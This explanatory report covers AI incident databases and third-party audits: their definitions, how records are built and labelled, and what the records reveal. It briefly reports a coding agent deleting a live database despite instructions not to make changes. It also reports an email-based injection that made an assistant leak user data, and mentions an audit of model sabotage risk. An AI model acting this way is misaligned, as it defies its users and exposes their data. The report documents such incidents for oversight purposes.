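# AI incident databases and third-party audits as early means of monitoring AI harms

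## What are AI incident databases and third-party audits, and why did they come before regulation?

AI incident databases and third-party audits are two ways of finding out how artificial intelligence harms people. An incident database collects records of events, such as a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian or a lawyer filing a brief full of cases that a chatbot invented. Each record describes what happened, which system was involved and who was harmed. In a third-party audit, people independent of the developer and its customers examine an AI system or the company behind it. They look for faults whether or not anyone has complained.

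An incident database can only record a failure after it has happened and somebody has noticed it. Auditors can catch a fault before it hurts anyone, but they mostly find the kinds of fault they thought to test for. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason to keep incident records: testing before release covers the failures that testers anticipate, but attacks and unplanned uses cause others once a system is in use.

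### What counts as an incident

Most of the public records rely on two definitions. The first comes from the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection curated by human editors. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an event in which an AI system "is implicated" in an "alleged" harm or near miss. The harm can affect people, their property or the environment. The guide uses "alleged" because the editors collect publicly documented claims without ruling on whether each one is true. "Implicated" sets a fairly low bar for causation. The system need not be the main cause, but editors ask whether the same harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. For example, if a company gathers staff data to train a model and then leaks it through ordinary failures of access control, the leak counts as a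 data breach rather than an AI incident.

The other definition comes from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, describe an incident as an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to one of four kinds of harm:

- injury or damage to people's health, including mental health;
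- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

Because the list includes development, a company that trains a model on copyrighted text could cause an incident before anyone has used the model. A firm's lost money or reputation also counts as harm to property.

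The two definitions differ on near misses, events that caused no harm but could easily have done so. Atherton and McGregor give the example of a robot that moves dangerously until a worker standing nearby cuts the power. The AIID counts this as an incident. If the robot instead detects its abnormal movement and shuts itself down, AIID editors will usually not treat the event as a near miss, because the safeguard worked. Perset and Aranda require actual harm for an incident and classify near misses as hazards, so anyone comparing totals from the two sources has to account for the difference.

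The OECD defines a hazard as an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. For example, a hospital has a hazard from the day it installs software for reading X-rays that nobody has tested on children. The AIID's nearest equivalent is the "issue". *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) explains that two years after its launch, the database had a backlog of submissions describing risks rather than events, and needed a separate category for them. A paper demonstrating a theoretical attack on a class of models counts as an issue until somebody carries out the attack.

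*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines "hazard" and "vulnerability" identically, as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. It distinguishes the terms only by who uses them, with safety engineers saying "hazard" and security professionals saying "vulnerability". In practice, a vulnerability is usually a weakness that an attacker can exploit. For example, a customer-service chatbot that can change passwords has a vulnerability if a stranger can persuade it to hand over someone else's account.

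*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025 and included near misses in its own definition. A year later, Sidhu and colleagues still listed the boundary between incidents and near misses as an open problem. Legislators have mostly avoided this problem by defining narrower categories of events that companies must report, such as "serious incidents" in the EU AI Act.

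### Who audits, and what makes it an audit

Auditors in other fields classify audits by who does them. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), an international standard, defines a first-party audit as one that a company does of itself, even if an outside consultant does the work under the company's control. A second-party audit is done by someone with a user's interest in the product. The American standards institute ANSI gives the example of a manufacturer checking a supplier's quality controls. A police force testing face recognition software before buying it would also be doing a second-party audit. A third-party auditor is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the product.

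Writers on AI use these terms less consistently. They disagree, for example, about how to classify a consultancy that an AI company selects and pays. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) calls it a second-party auditor, because a third party must have no contract with the developer. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, call it an internal auditor, as they do even the "independent auditors" that large online platforms must hire under the EU's Digital Services Act. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, report a convention under which it can count as a third party. Their example is the non-profit Business for Social Responsibility, which Facebook engaged to assess the human rights effects of its entry into Myanmar. They add that the same convention does not count investigations by journalists and academics as audits, even though such work has exposed many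 of the known faults in AI systems.

The ISO test of independence is probably the most workable of these, provided payment counts as something that can weaken independence. A reader who sees "third-party audit" in a press release still needs to know who chose the auditor, who paid, and who could have stopped publication.

An audit also differs from several activities that people often call audits. Suppose a company sells software that screens job applications. A tester who feeds it a thousand invented CVs and measures how many women and how many men it passes has carried out an evaluation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses that word for any activity that measures or analyses an AI system or the organisation operating it. Under the ISO/IEC definition of an audit, the auditor must also judge the evidence against requirements fixed beforehand. For hiring software,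 one such requirement could be the American four-fifths rule, under which a selection rate for one group below 80 percent of another's is a warning sign of discrimination. The auditor might also check a particular claim, such as the company's statement that it removed applicants' names from its training data. Brundage and colleagues call that verification.

Certification follows the examination and is a third party's formal statement that the product meets the requirements. A company can also make this statement about its own product, which ISO/IEC calls a declaration, but neither is a legal guarantee.

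An incident investigation, by contrast, starts with a harm and works back to its causes. If a rejected applicant is found to have been discriminated against, for example, investigators look for the causes in the software and in the decisions of the people who ran it. A database entry is usually much less detailed, because editors summarise what others have published and can seldom establish causes themselves.

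### How the two began

Before 2020, people who wanted a history of AI failures kept their own lists on Google Docs and the code-sharing site GitHub. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) criticized these lists as hard to search, incomplete and shaped by one person's view. McGregor created the AI Incident Database (AIID) to address these problems. It opened with more than 1,000 reports from the popular, trade and academic press, some contributed by people who had kept the earlier lists.

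McGregor based the database's design on aviation's searchable archive of past failures and computer security's numbering system. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list, which had some 141,000 entries at the time, gives every publicly known computer security weakness an identifier, so that everyone can refer to it by the same number. *When AI Systems Fail*, Partnership on AI's post announcing the database, explains that aviation calls a cockpit fire an "incident" if the crew quickly puts it out and an "accident" if it burns someone. AI writers, however, use "incident" for both, or, in the OECD's case, only for events that cause harm.

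The AIID's host, the Partnership on AI, also influenced its design. Technology companies fund the Partnership, and corporate partners share its board with civil society groups. In 2018 one of its working groups considered endorsing a Google competition meant to reduce bias in image recognition, but gave up after members disagreed over whether anyone should improve such systems for use on people at all. Such a body could hardly judge its members' products, so McGregor built the database to hold conflicting accounts of an event side by side and left classification to whoever wanted to add it. One earlier list, kept by Charlie Pownall, continues as AIAAIC, a repository covering algorithms and automation as well as AI. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) names it and the AIID as the two prominent databases still actively maintained. The OECD later added its own AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor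 (AIM).

Outside audits are older than incident databases. *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (Sweeney, 2013) tested whether Google's advertising system treated names differently by race. The test required only a web browser. Sweeney compiled 2,184 full names of real people whose first names were given mostly to black or mostly to white babies, searched for them on two websites that carried Google's ads, and recorded which ads appeared. Searches for people called DeShawn, Darnell or Jermaine brought up ads hinting at an arrest record at least 81 percent of the time on both sites. For Geoffrey, Jill and Emma, the figure was at most 60 percent on one site and 29 percent on the other. The ads appeared whether or not the advertiser held an arrest record for the name.

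Other researchers automated the approach. *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (2014) describes a program that created simulated users, set their gender on Google's settings page and sent them to job sites. Google showed the "male" group ads for a service promoting highly paid jobs 1,852 times and the "female" group 318 times. Most of the gap came from two ads for that one service, so a small change in who was advertising that week might have erased it. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021), a review of such work, found 62 audits of algorithms in public use, in which researchers collected outputs directly, built fake users or paid real ones to run tests. Birhane and colleagues, searching more widely, counted 341 academic audit studies published between 2018 and 2022.

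### Why neither had to wait for a law

Incident databases and third-party audits could both rely on what was already public. Database editors drew on press accounts of harm. The OECD's monitor still relies on news, using a service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day, according to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Auditors could test search engines, advertising systems and later chatbots because anyone could use them.

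Some developers also volunteer for outside review. Brundage and colleagues describe government institutes in Britain and the United States that tested models before release and found safety problems, which the developers then fixed. METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed a report by the AI company Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its models. Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first audits to reach even the lowest of their four proposed levels of assurance.

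Unlike legislators, volunteers could also start with a rough definition and fix it later, as the AIID did with its backlog of issues. A legal definition decides who must report what, and mistakes in it have serious consequences. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* reports that the organization's experts and policymakers spent more than 18 months agreeing on their non-binding definitions.

It is unusual for incident databases and third-party audits to come before regulation. Brundage and colleagues recall that the United States required approval of drugs before sale only after the medicine sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937, and they find the same pattern in many other industries. Government agencies already oversaw some uses of AI in these years, but no general duty yet covered AI as such. Raji and colleagues note that American transport investigators were analysing crashes of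 self-driving cars and that the drug regulator was approving medical devices that use AI.

### What a voluntary start left out

Because disclosure is not required, the databases depend on what becomes public. The OECD acknowledges that its monitor probably captures only a subset of incidents, and it does not verify the articles it collects. Near misses are the most likely to be left out. For example, a bank clerk who stops a customer from sending money to a cloned voice has no reason to tell a newspaper. Sidhu and colleagues observe that mature high-risk industries collect near misses systematically and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

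AI auditors had no right to see companies' internal information. Raji and colleagues surveyed audit systems in fields such as finance, health and environmental protection and found that every one gave auditors some access to confidential information. Researchers studying AI from outside had to infer causes from outputs, and often could not. Sweeney showed that the arrest ads were correlated with race, but not why. The advertiser said it had given Google the same ad text for groups of last names, regardless of first name. If so, the cause may have been Google's system or the habits of the people clicking on the ads. Finding the cause would have required the companies' own records.

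Outside auditors also work without legal protection, and Birhane and colleagues warn that companies can retaliate against auditors who criticise them. When a developer grants access, it usually does so under a private contract and has considerable influence over the timing, scope and publication of the work. Brundage and colleagues report that only a few developers took part in such arrangements as of December 2025. The rest could decline, which left outsiders to test whatever an ordinary customer could use.

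## How is an AI incident database built?

Editors at the AI Incident Database (AIID) turn published accounts of harm into records by hand, while language models do nearly all of this work at the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). The method affects which events qualify, how many records one event produces and how much a reader can learn from each.

AIID Incident 1697 is a useful example to follow through the process because it is not obviously about AI. A police officer in Costa Mesa, California, used his department's licence-plate readers to track a woman he was having an affair with and her romantic partners. The readers, from the company Flock Safety, use AI to recognise the plates of passing cars and store the sightings for police to search. According to the local news site New Santa Ana (2026), the officer was still using the system in June 2024, six months after the department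 put him on leave, to find the address of the woman's new boyfriend. Lin reported in the Los Angeles Times that he pleaded guilty to three misdemeanours, including unauthorised computer access.

### Submitting a report

The AIID separates reports from incidents. A report is one source document, such as a news article, a court filing or a press release. An incident is the event itself, which editors give its own number and describe in their own words. Several reports can document one incident.

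Anyone can submit a report through a form on the website. Atherton and McGregor ask for the report's web address, title, author, publication date and full text. The submitter also classifies the report as an "incident" or an "issue", the AIID's word for a risk that has not yet led to an event. Editors may remove advertising and menus but must not reword the source, so that others can check the record against the original text. They may use AI tools, but they must open the source and confirm any quotation, date or web address that a tool produces.

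By 2024, 96 named people had submitted reports from about 1,200 websites to the AI Incident Database, according to an account by people who built and edited it (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*). Editors also look for incidents themselves. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) describes searching news and fact-checking sites in the Balkans and south-eastern Europe for incidents the database had missed. As a result, the 109 incidents that editors added between February and April 2026 include deepfake health advertisements that circulated in Croatia and Bulgaria in 2024.

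In September 2026, the AI Incident Database's front page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, listed only one report for Incident 1697, a press release from the Orange County district attorney. Atherton and McGregor rank such official documents above news coverage, provided the public can read and understand them. The release is good evidence of what the officer admitted, though it comes from the prosecutors in his case.

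### Deciding whether the event qualifies

Editors check whether each submission describes a specific event they can identify, whether the event involved an AI system, whether the system helped cause the harm, whether anyone was harmed or nearly harmed, and whether at least one source supports the essential facts.

Only the question about cause is difficult for Incident 1697. The plate reader did not malfunction, and the officer also searched other police databases that may not have involved AI. He could have followed the woman's car himself, but he could hardly have reconstructed where several people had been driving without cameras that read every passing plate, so the tracking would probably not have happened in the same way. Atherton and McGregor also list surveillance among the malicious uses that can make an event an AI incident. The case differs from the leak of staff data that they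 exclude because an AI system produced the plate records.

The threshold for harm is fairly low. A court filing that lawyers had to correct can qualify, as can an unjustified suspension of someone's account. But editors normally reject a chatbot's wrong answer that nobody relied on, or a service outage that merely annoyed users, even thousands of them. An invented legal citation becomes an incident when a lawyer files it in court, but not if a colleague catches it in a draft.

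Harm to society as a whole is harder to judge. Paeth and colleagues discuss Incident 348, in which YouTube's recommendation system reportedly showed more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the election's legitimacy. It is unclear whether any one viewer suffered harm. The editors accepted the case because they considered that polarising political debate can itself harm society, but they concede that such records are the hardest to analyse and compare. An editor might classify the same submission differently today, because under the October 2026 guide a study that reports only a statistical pattern, without identifiable events, normally counts as an issue rather than an incident.

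### Grouping reports under one number

Before creating an incident record, editors search for an existing one about the same event. If they find one, they add the new report to it. They usually file reports of later lawsuits, recalls and apologies under the original incident too. For example, if a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator later investigates, editors add the regulator's notice as another report on the same incident.

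Editors date an incident to the day the harmful event happened or, for a longer episode, the day harm first occurred. They use the date of a lawsuit or news story only when they cannot establish the earlier date. Incident 1697 should therefore carry the date of the officer's first documented misuse of the plate readers, not the date of his guilty plea.

Some events have no clear beginning or end. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Paeth and colleagues could not tell when the faulty component came into use. They could not say when the harm ended either, because many children had gone into foster care. They also saw a case for treating the harm to each family as a separate incident, which would have created a very large number of records. The AIID has a single record for the scandal, Incident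 101.

Disinformation campaigns raise a similar problem. Editors can create one record for a campaign and a separate, linked record for a well-documented event within it, but they are not supposed to create a record for every post or image.

McGregor and colleagues proposed a further category, the variant, for a separate event that involves the same AI system as a known incident and has similar causes and harm. A translation program that makes the same sexist error for many users could produce thousands of variants. Without such a category, editors would have to choose between writing thousands of full records and ignoring all but the first.

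Editors do not always group incidents as variants where they could. The AI Incident Database's *Flock Safety* page lists at least ten incidents in which police officers allegedly misused the company's plate readers, mostly to follow partners, former partners or other individuals. A Florida officer ran 717 searches for his estranged wife's car, and a Kansas police chief tracked a former girlfriend and her new boyfriend 228 times. On a plain reading of the definition, most of these could be variants of one another, but each has its own incident number. Atherton and McGregor allow separate numbers where a merged record would hide different people, places or official responses, and here it probably would. As a result, a search for Flock returns many incidents, while another system that fails just as often may have one incident with a list of variants.

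Finding the right incident for each report takes time. Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025), in *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, tested whether software could help, using 3,805 reports on 815 incidents from the AIID. Their program works in three steps:

1. It joins the title and text of each report, and does the same for each incident.
2. A small language model converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
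3. The program compares the report's numbers with those of every incident and ranks the incidents from most to least similar.

The correct incident was among the first three for 98 percent of the test reports. With titles alone, the figure was 77 percent. An older method that looks for shared words reached only 58 percent, even with the full text.

This is a good result for a tool that offers an editor three suggestions, but it does not show that software could do the matching alone. Every report in the test belonged to an incident already in the collection, so the program never had to recognise a new event. The Flock cases would probably be difficult for it, because articles about different officers describe nearly the same conduct in nearly the same words. Accuracy started at 92 percent, fell to 88 and ended at 95 as the researchers added newer reports to the training data. Russo and colleagues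 had not tried the program in the AIID's daily work.

### Writing the record and naming those involved

Editors write a title and a description of about 500 characters. They use words such as "allegedly" or "reportedly" for unproven claims, and are meant to drop them once a court has made a finding or the party has admitted the event. The title of Incident 1697 still has "Reportedly" despite the guilty plea, while the title of a similar case from Kechi, Kansas, in which the officer also pleaded guilty, does not. Some inconsistency is likely because editors handle many incidents quickly. In the next *AI Incident Roundup* (2026), Atherton counted 148 new incidents in three months.

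Four fields then identify the system, its developer, its deployer and the people harmed. Editors add a specific name and, where it helps, a general class. For Incident 1697, the deployers include the officer and the Costa Mesa Police Department. The harmed parties include the woman and her partners, whom the record does not name, and the general class "victims of stalking". Researchers can use the classes to find comparable cases without knowing any names.

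The "deployer" field covers anyone who operated the system or chose to use it, so listing the police department there does not mean the department approved of the searches. Entries can also end up in the wrong field, as in another Flock case where the database lists "Privacy" and "Surveillance technology" as developers.

### Adding labels from a taxonomy

The basic record describes what happened. Comparing incidents by type of harm or by cause requires classifying them, and the AIID allows outside groups to add their own taxonomies. The three main taxonomies record different things.

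The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, built a taxonomy of harm. According to the summary in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026), an annotator must find four elements before recording an AI harm: someone or something that experienced the harm, a harmful event or issue, an AI system, and a direct link between that system and the harm. The annotator then separates tangible harm, such as an injury or a financial loss, from intangible harm, which nobody can observe directly. The officer's victims in Incident 1697 suffered mainly intangible harm, a loss of privacy. Intangible harm is harder to label consistently because it depends on social norms. Paeth and colleagues report that clearer definitions and examples reduced disagreement between annotators but did not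 remove it.

The Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy (GMF) covers technical causes. Annotators record what the system was for, which AI techniques it used and why it failed. They mark each answer as "known" or "potential", quote the passage that supports it and explain their reasoning. They need both labels because news reports seldom contain enough technical detail to settle the cause. In Toledo, Ohio, for example, a Flock license plate reader mistakenly matched a man's truck to a stolen plate. Police stopped him at gunpoint and released a dog that bit him. An annotator could mark the system's goal, reading plates, as "known", but the reason for the misreading would probably be only "potential" unless Flock or the police explained it.

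GMF is much less useful for Incident 1697, where the technology worked and a person abused it. Paeth and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which also applies to most deepfakes.

The third taxonomy comes from the MIT AI Risk Repository and has two parts. The causal part records whether a human or an AI system caused the harm, whether the act was intentional, and whether it happened before or after deployment. Incident 1697 would count as human, intentional and after deployment. The other part sorts incidents into risk domains, such as discrimination, privacy and security, or misuse by malicious actors. If an officer uses a police database to stalk someone, the incident could reasonably go under privacy and security or under misuse by malicious actors, so even a simple case can require judgement.

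None of the three taxonomies has been applied to every AIID record. In 2024, when the database held more than 750 incidents, 214 had CSET labels and 188 had GMF labels. Krawczyk and colleagues found that taxonomy fields were still filled in unevenly in 2026 and most reports had only the basic information.

MIT's researchers have come much closer to full coverage by using language models to label incidents. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* takes its reports from the AIID and collects no incidents of its own. In March 2026 it counted 1,366 incidents and 5,499 reports, when new AIID records were numbered between 1362 and 1470. Besides the causal and domain labels, it offers views by risk level under the EU AI Act, by type of harm (using categories based on CSET's), and by effect on national security. It also scores each incident's severity in ten categories of harm and rates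 confidence in the information.

A model can label a thousand incidents much faster than a team of annotators, and it can relabel them whenever the categories change. But nobody routinely reviews the labels by hand. MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot that compared eight models with expert reviewers to test whether models could classify incidents as consistently as people. The tracker also takes its incidents from the AIID, whose editors choose what to include, so the two are not independent sources.

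### How the OECD's monitor works

AIM starts from news articles that a commercial service, Event Registry, has already grouped into "events", each a cluster of articles about the same happening. The OECD describes the rest of the process, which it has used since November 2024:

1. AIM retrieves the events that Event Registry has tagged with AI-related concepts, such as machine learning or facial recognition. There are about 1,000 a day.
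2. A small model, GPT-4o mini, reads a summary of each event and discards those that seem unrelated to harm. A larger one, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
3. The same models classify the individual articles, and the event takes the most common answer. If two of three articles describe a hazard, the event becomes a hazard.
4. Another model, o3-mini, writes a title and summary and adds labels for country, type of harm, severity and the people affected. It works from three articles by different outlets, which the system picks by the outlets' ranking in their own countries.
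5. The system finds the ten most similar events already in AIM, and o3-mini decides whether the new one belongs with any of them.

The OECD's description of AIM doesn't include a step where a person approves each record. It gives the output as about 10 incidents and hazards a day in one place and 30 in another. By September 2026 the OECD's list had grown to about 17,000, roughly ten times the AIID's highest incident number. Much of the difference arises because AIM includes hazards and takes in far more news than a few editors could read.

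The labels are brief. OECD's *Police Misuse of Flock AI License Plate Cameras Sparks Legal and Privacy Concerns* (2026), an AIM record, covers officers in Georgia and California who ran searches for personal reasons or tracked protesters. The model labeled the types of harm "human or fundamental rights" and "public interest" and the people affected "general public", although the summary describes narrower groups. The severity label is "AI incident", which does not indicate how serious the harm was. AIM also publishes the model's reasons for each classification, which helps readers spot problems. In this record, the reasons mention arrests and citizens' privacy concerns but not the personal searches that open the summary.

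Incident 1697 should qualify for AIM under the OECD's definition, because someone used an AI system to violate other people's rights. The OECD's *Milwaukee Police Officer Misuses AI License Plate System for Personal Surveillance* (2026) is a close precedent. It records one officer who tracked a romantic partner and that person's former partner more than 170 times.

The system is less certain to find the Costa Mesa case, because a press release on a prosecutor's website is not a news article. If a newspaper covered the case but mentioned only "confidential law enforcement databases", Event Registry might not tag the story as being about AI, and then no model would process it. An AIID editor reading the same story can look up what the database was.

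The case could also be recorded only as part of a larger one. The Georgia and California record covers several officers, and OECD's *AI-Powered License Plate Cameras Raise Privacy and Rights Concerns in the US* (2026) mentions a former officer's tracking of individuals as one part of a national controversy about Flock. Conversely, one case can be split into several records. AIM adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as a separate event. An arrest and a guilty plea months apart could therefore become two AIM incidents, where the AIID would have one.

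### Broader and narrower collections

AIAAIC, the repository that grew out of Charlie Pownall's list, also relies on people to select and describe its entries. It accepts "controversies" alongside incidents, so its curators can include a disputed system before anyone has shown that it caused harm. The officer's misuse of the plate readers would qualify. Because AIAAIC is not limited to AI, its curators would not have to decide whether a plate reader counts as AI or how much the AI contributed. According to *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), the entries cover risks and harms, the sector, the system and its governance.

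Kumar and colleagues built a much narrower registry that covers AI agents, which are systems that act through software tools or with authority a user has delegated to them. General databases do not consistently record details that matter for agents, such as which tools the system could use, how independently it acted and whether a safeguard failed. The researchers searched 17 kinds of source, including existing incident databases, security advisories and court records. They found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, which left 487 records.

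Each record needs a working source and a word-for-word quotation that establishes the event. Kumar and colleagues set aside another 52 leads because they could not retrieve support for them. One person assigned or settled the labels, and a second, who could see those labels, checked all 487 records. This check could catch mistakes but not measure how often two people would agree independently. The researchers also disclose that their employer sells security products for AI agents, which gives it an interest in how serious the problem looks.

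The registry's most useful feature is a field that separates realised harm from demonstrated capability. Realised harm includes a July 2025 case in which a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a company's live database after repeated instructions not to make changes. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a specially written email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak a user's data. This counts as demonstrated capability because nobody documented any harm to a customer. Of the 487 records, 285 come from research demonstrations or from researchers and companies disclosing a weakness, and only five of those involved realised harm. AIID editors would normally classify the other 280 as issues.

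Incident 1697 falls outside the registry because a plate reader is neither a generative model nor a machine that moves and acts by itself, and the officer did the tracking.

The table compares the five collections. The AIID's figure is the highest incident number on its Flock page in November 2026. It may differ slightly from the number of active records because editors sometimes merge duplicates.

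| Database | Size | Sources | What qualifies | Who labels the records | Would Incident 1697 qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Numbers up to at least 1761 (November 2026) | Public documents that users submit or editors find | Alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated | Editors; outside annotators add CSET and GMF labels to some records | Yes |
| AIM | About 17,048 incidents and hazards (September 2026) | News articles from Event Registry | Actual harm (incident) or plausible future harm (hazard) | Language models | Yes by definition, if the news service tags the story as AI |
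| AIAAIC | – | Public sources | Incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms or automation | Human curators | Very probably |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | 1,366 incidents (March 2026) | AIID reports | Whatever the AIID includes | Language models | Yes, through the AIID |
| Agent Incident Registry | 487 records (September 2026) | 17 kinds of public source | Harm, attacks, weaknesses and tests involving AI agents or autonomous machines | One human curator, with a second reviewer | No |

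## What have incident records revealed?

The AIID recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The OECD's AIM recorded 435 incidents and hazards in January 2026 alone, with a six-month average of 326 a month, as ComplexDiscovery reported from the same survey. These figures count what people recorded, and they can rise because of wider AI use or closer press attention as well as greater danger. The AIID's totals for past years also keep changing, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025).

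*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) counted 9,001 incidents across the AIID, AIM and AIAAIC between January 2016 and early September 2026, after removing AIM's hazards and merging duplicates. Of these, 6,129 came from AIM.

Three kinds of harm make up nearly three-quarters of the AIID's incidents: discrimination and toxic content, AI system failures, and malicious use such as scams. The mix differs in a sample that includes AIM. Of 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues linked to companies with US securities filings, 42 percent were system failures, such as false information, unreliable performance or security weaknesses. Another 11 percent involved discriminatory or toxic content that harmed groups or society, and 9 percent damaged public information, democratic processes or the distribution of power. The sample excludes incidents in which no such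 company supplied or ran the system, so it probably understates scams by strangers using unknown tools.

AI often harms people who never chose to use it. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka sorted 962 AIID incidents by who was harmed. The victims included members of the public doing things they could not opt out of, such as walking down a street or visiting a hospital, in 39 percent of incidents. Users of the system were among the victims in 35 percent. These figures overlap because one incident can harm both groups.

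### Proving that a harm occurs

A single well-documented incident is enough to show that a kind of harm can happen, even if the database as a whole is unrepresentative. For example, in Incident 1695 of the AI Incident Database, software that took notes during an Australian patient's medical appointment reportedly added a false claim that she used illegal drugs. A hospital considering such software can decide that doctors should check the notes without knowing how often such errors happen.

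The strength of the evidence varies between entries. A Costa Mesa police officer who tracked his girlfriend with licence-plate readers pleaded guilty. At a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, students reportedly circulated AI-generated nude images of more than 30 female classmates. Students and staff had reportedly seen the images in private chats, but police had not recovered any, according to the coverage that Richards, Benn and Zilka examined. Each case has one incident number, so readers have to open the entries to see how the evidence differs.

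Incident records can also document harms that developers rarely warn about. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) compared the AIID with model cards, in which developers describe a model's uses and limits. They collected about 460,000 cards from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2024. Only 14 percent had a section on risks, and in most of those the developer had left the template blank. A language model extracted 37,401 statements of risk, including duplicates, from the sections that were filled in. It sorted these statements and the 869 incidents that the AIID held in January 2025 into the seven domains of the MIT AI Risk Repository.

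| Kind of harm | Share of AIID incidents | Share of risks in model cards |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 27% | 44% |
| Failures and limitations of the AI system | 24% | 37% |
| Malicious use | 22% | 4% |
| Misinformation | 13% | 10% |
| Privacy and security | 8% | 3% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 4% | under 2% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 2% | under 1% |

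The largest relative gap among the common harms is in malicious use. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone account for 15 percent of the incidents. In one incident, scammers used deepfake videos to take thousands of dollars from immigrants in Canada. The developer of one text-to-video model had listed the risk that it "outputs realistic faces", which is true but gives little idea of what to guard against.

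Academic researchers came closer to matching the incident record. Malicious use makes up 17 percent of the risks that the MIT repository gathered from published frameworks. But misinformation makes up only 6 percent, and socioeconomic and environmental harm makes up 18 percent, far more than its share of incidents. Rao and colleagues do not regard the emphasis on socioeconomic and environmental harm as a mistake, because such harms develop slowly and seldom make the news. That seems right, and it means that a harm's absence from the AIID is weak evidence that it is rare.

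The comparison can't show that developers misjudge how likely each harm is. A model card lists what could go wrong with one model, while the AIID collects incidents that journalists chose to cover, and most models on Hugging Face have probably never featured in one. Still, anyone releasing a video generator today has documented cases of fraud to consider, so a model card that warns only that the model "outputs realistic faces" is inadequate.

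### Showing that a failure recurs

A company can dismiss one incident as a fluke or blame the user, but that becomes harder when similar incidents accumulate, as with the police officers who misused Flock's licence-plate readers. Richards, Benn and Zilka studied 962 incidents and found 41 Tesla crashes in one category alone. They also found 44 scams or attempted scams, nearly all using deepfakes, and seven incidents involving police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire by sound. In one of the ShotSpotter incidents, a Chicago man spent nearly a year in custody before prosecutors dropped the case for lack of evidence.

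Repeated incidents can change whom people hold responsible. After crashes involving automated driving, the public often blames the human driver. But when a Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked police car in California, a journalist pointed out that it was the third reported collision of this kind with an emergency vehicle, and asked why Tesla was allowed to offer a system that the company itself called a beta.

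A group of similar incidents may also suggest a common cause. In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, de Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026) asked how often AI causes trouble at work because it behaves differently from what workers need. They started with 1,256 AIID incidents, of which a language model classified 286 as having happened at work. They could analyse 214 of these, because the incidents involved tasks on which they had also surveyed workers. (Their abstract mentions 1,524 reports, a figure that matches none of the counts in the paper's description of its method.)

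In the survey, 202 workers rated AI systems on 12 pairs of opposite traits, such as practical or imaginative, for tasks they knew well. The language model then read the news coverage of each incident and judged whether the system had shown the trait workers did not want, and whether the incident would still have happened if it had shown the opposite trait. The researchers attributed an incident to a mismatch when the first answer was yes and the second was no.

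By this test, a mismatch contributed to 179 of the 214 incidents, or 84 percent. Most often, the system was "basic" where workers wanted it "precise". In the legal sector, the main problem was overly imaginative systems. South African lawyers, for instance, used a tool supposedly trained on the country's precedents, and it invented case law for an urgent court filing. In human resources, systems tended to be fast where workers wanted explanations. Amazon's software for managing delivery drivers led to dismissals based largely on punctuality, even when traffic or bad weather had caused the delay. Incidents involving overly fast systems declined over time, while those involving overly imaginative ones increased after 2022, as generative AI spread.

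The 84 percent figure is less informative than it looks because it partly restates that the AI made a mistake. A system that gives a wrong answer is almost by definition not precise enough. Two researchers checked the model's judgements on 100 incidents and mostly agreed with them, but they relied on the same incomplete news stories as the model.

De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues also attribute 74 percent of the mismatched tasks to developers, but the evidence for this claim is even weaker. They asked 197 American developers which traits they would prefer for each task, and held developers responsible where those preferences differed from the workers'. They did not establish that any of these developers had worked on the systems in the incidents, so the survey can't show who made the design decision behind a particular failure, though it is good evidence that developers and workers want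 different things from AI.

The recurring cases are useful even when their cause hasn't been established. A law firm choosing a research tool now knows to test it for invented citations, and an employer buying management software knows to ask whether a person reviews each dismissal.

### Showing who answers for a harm

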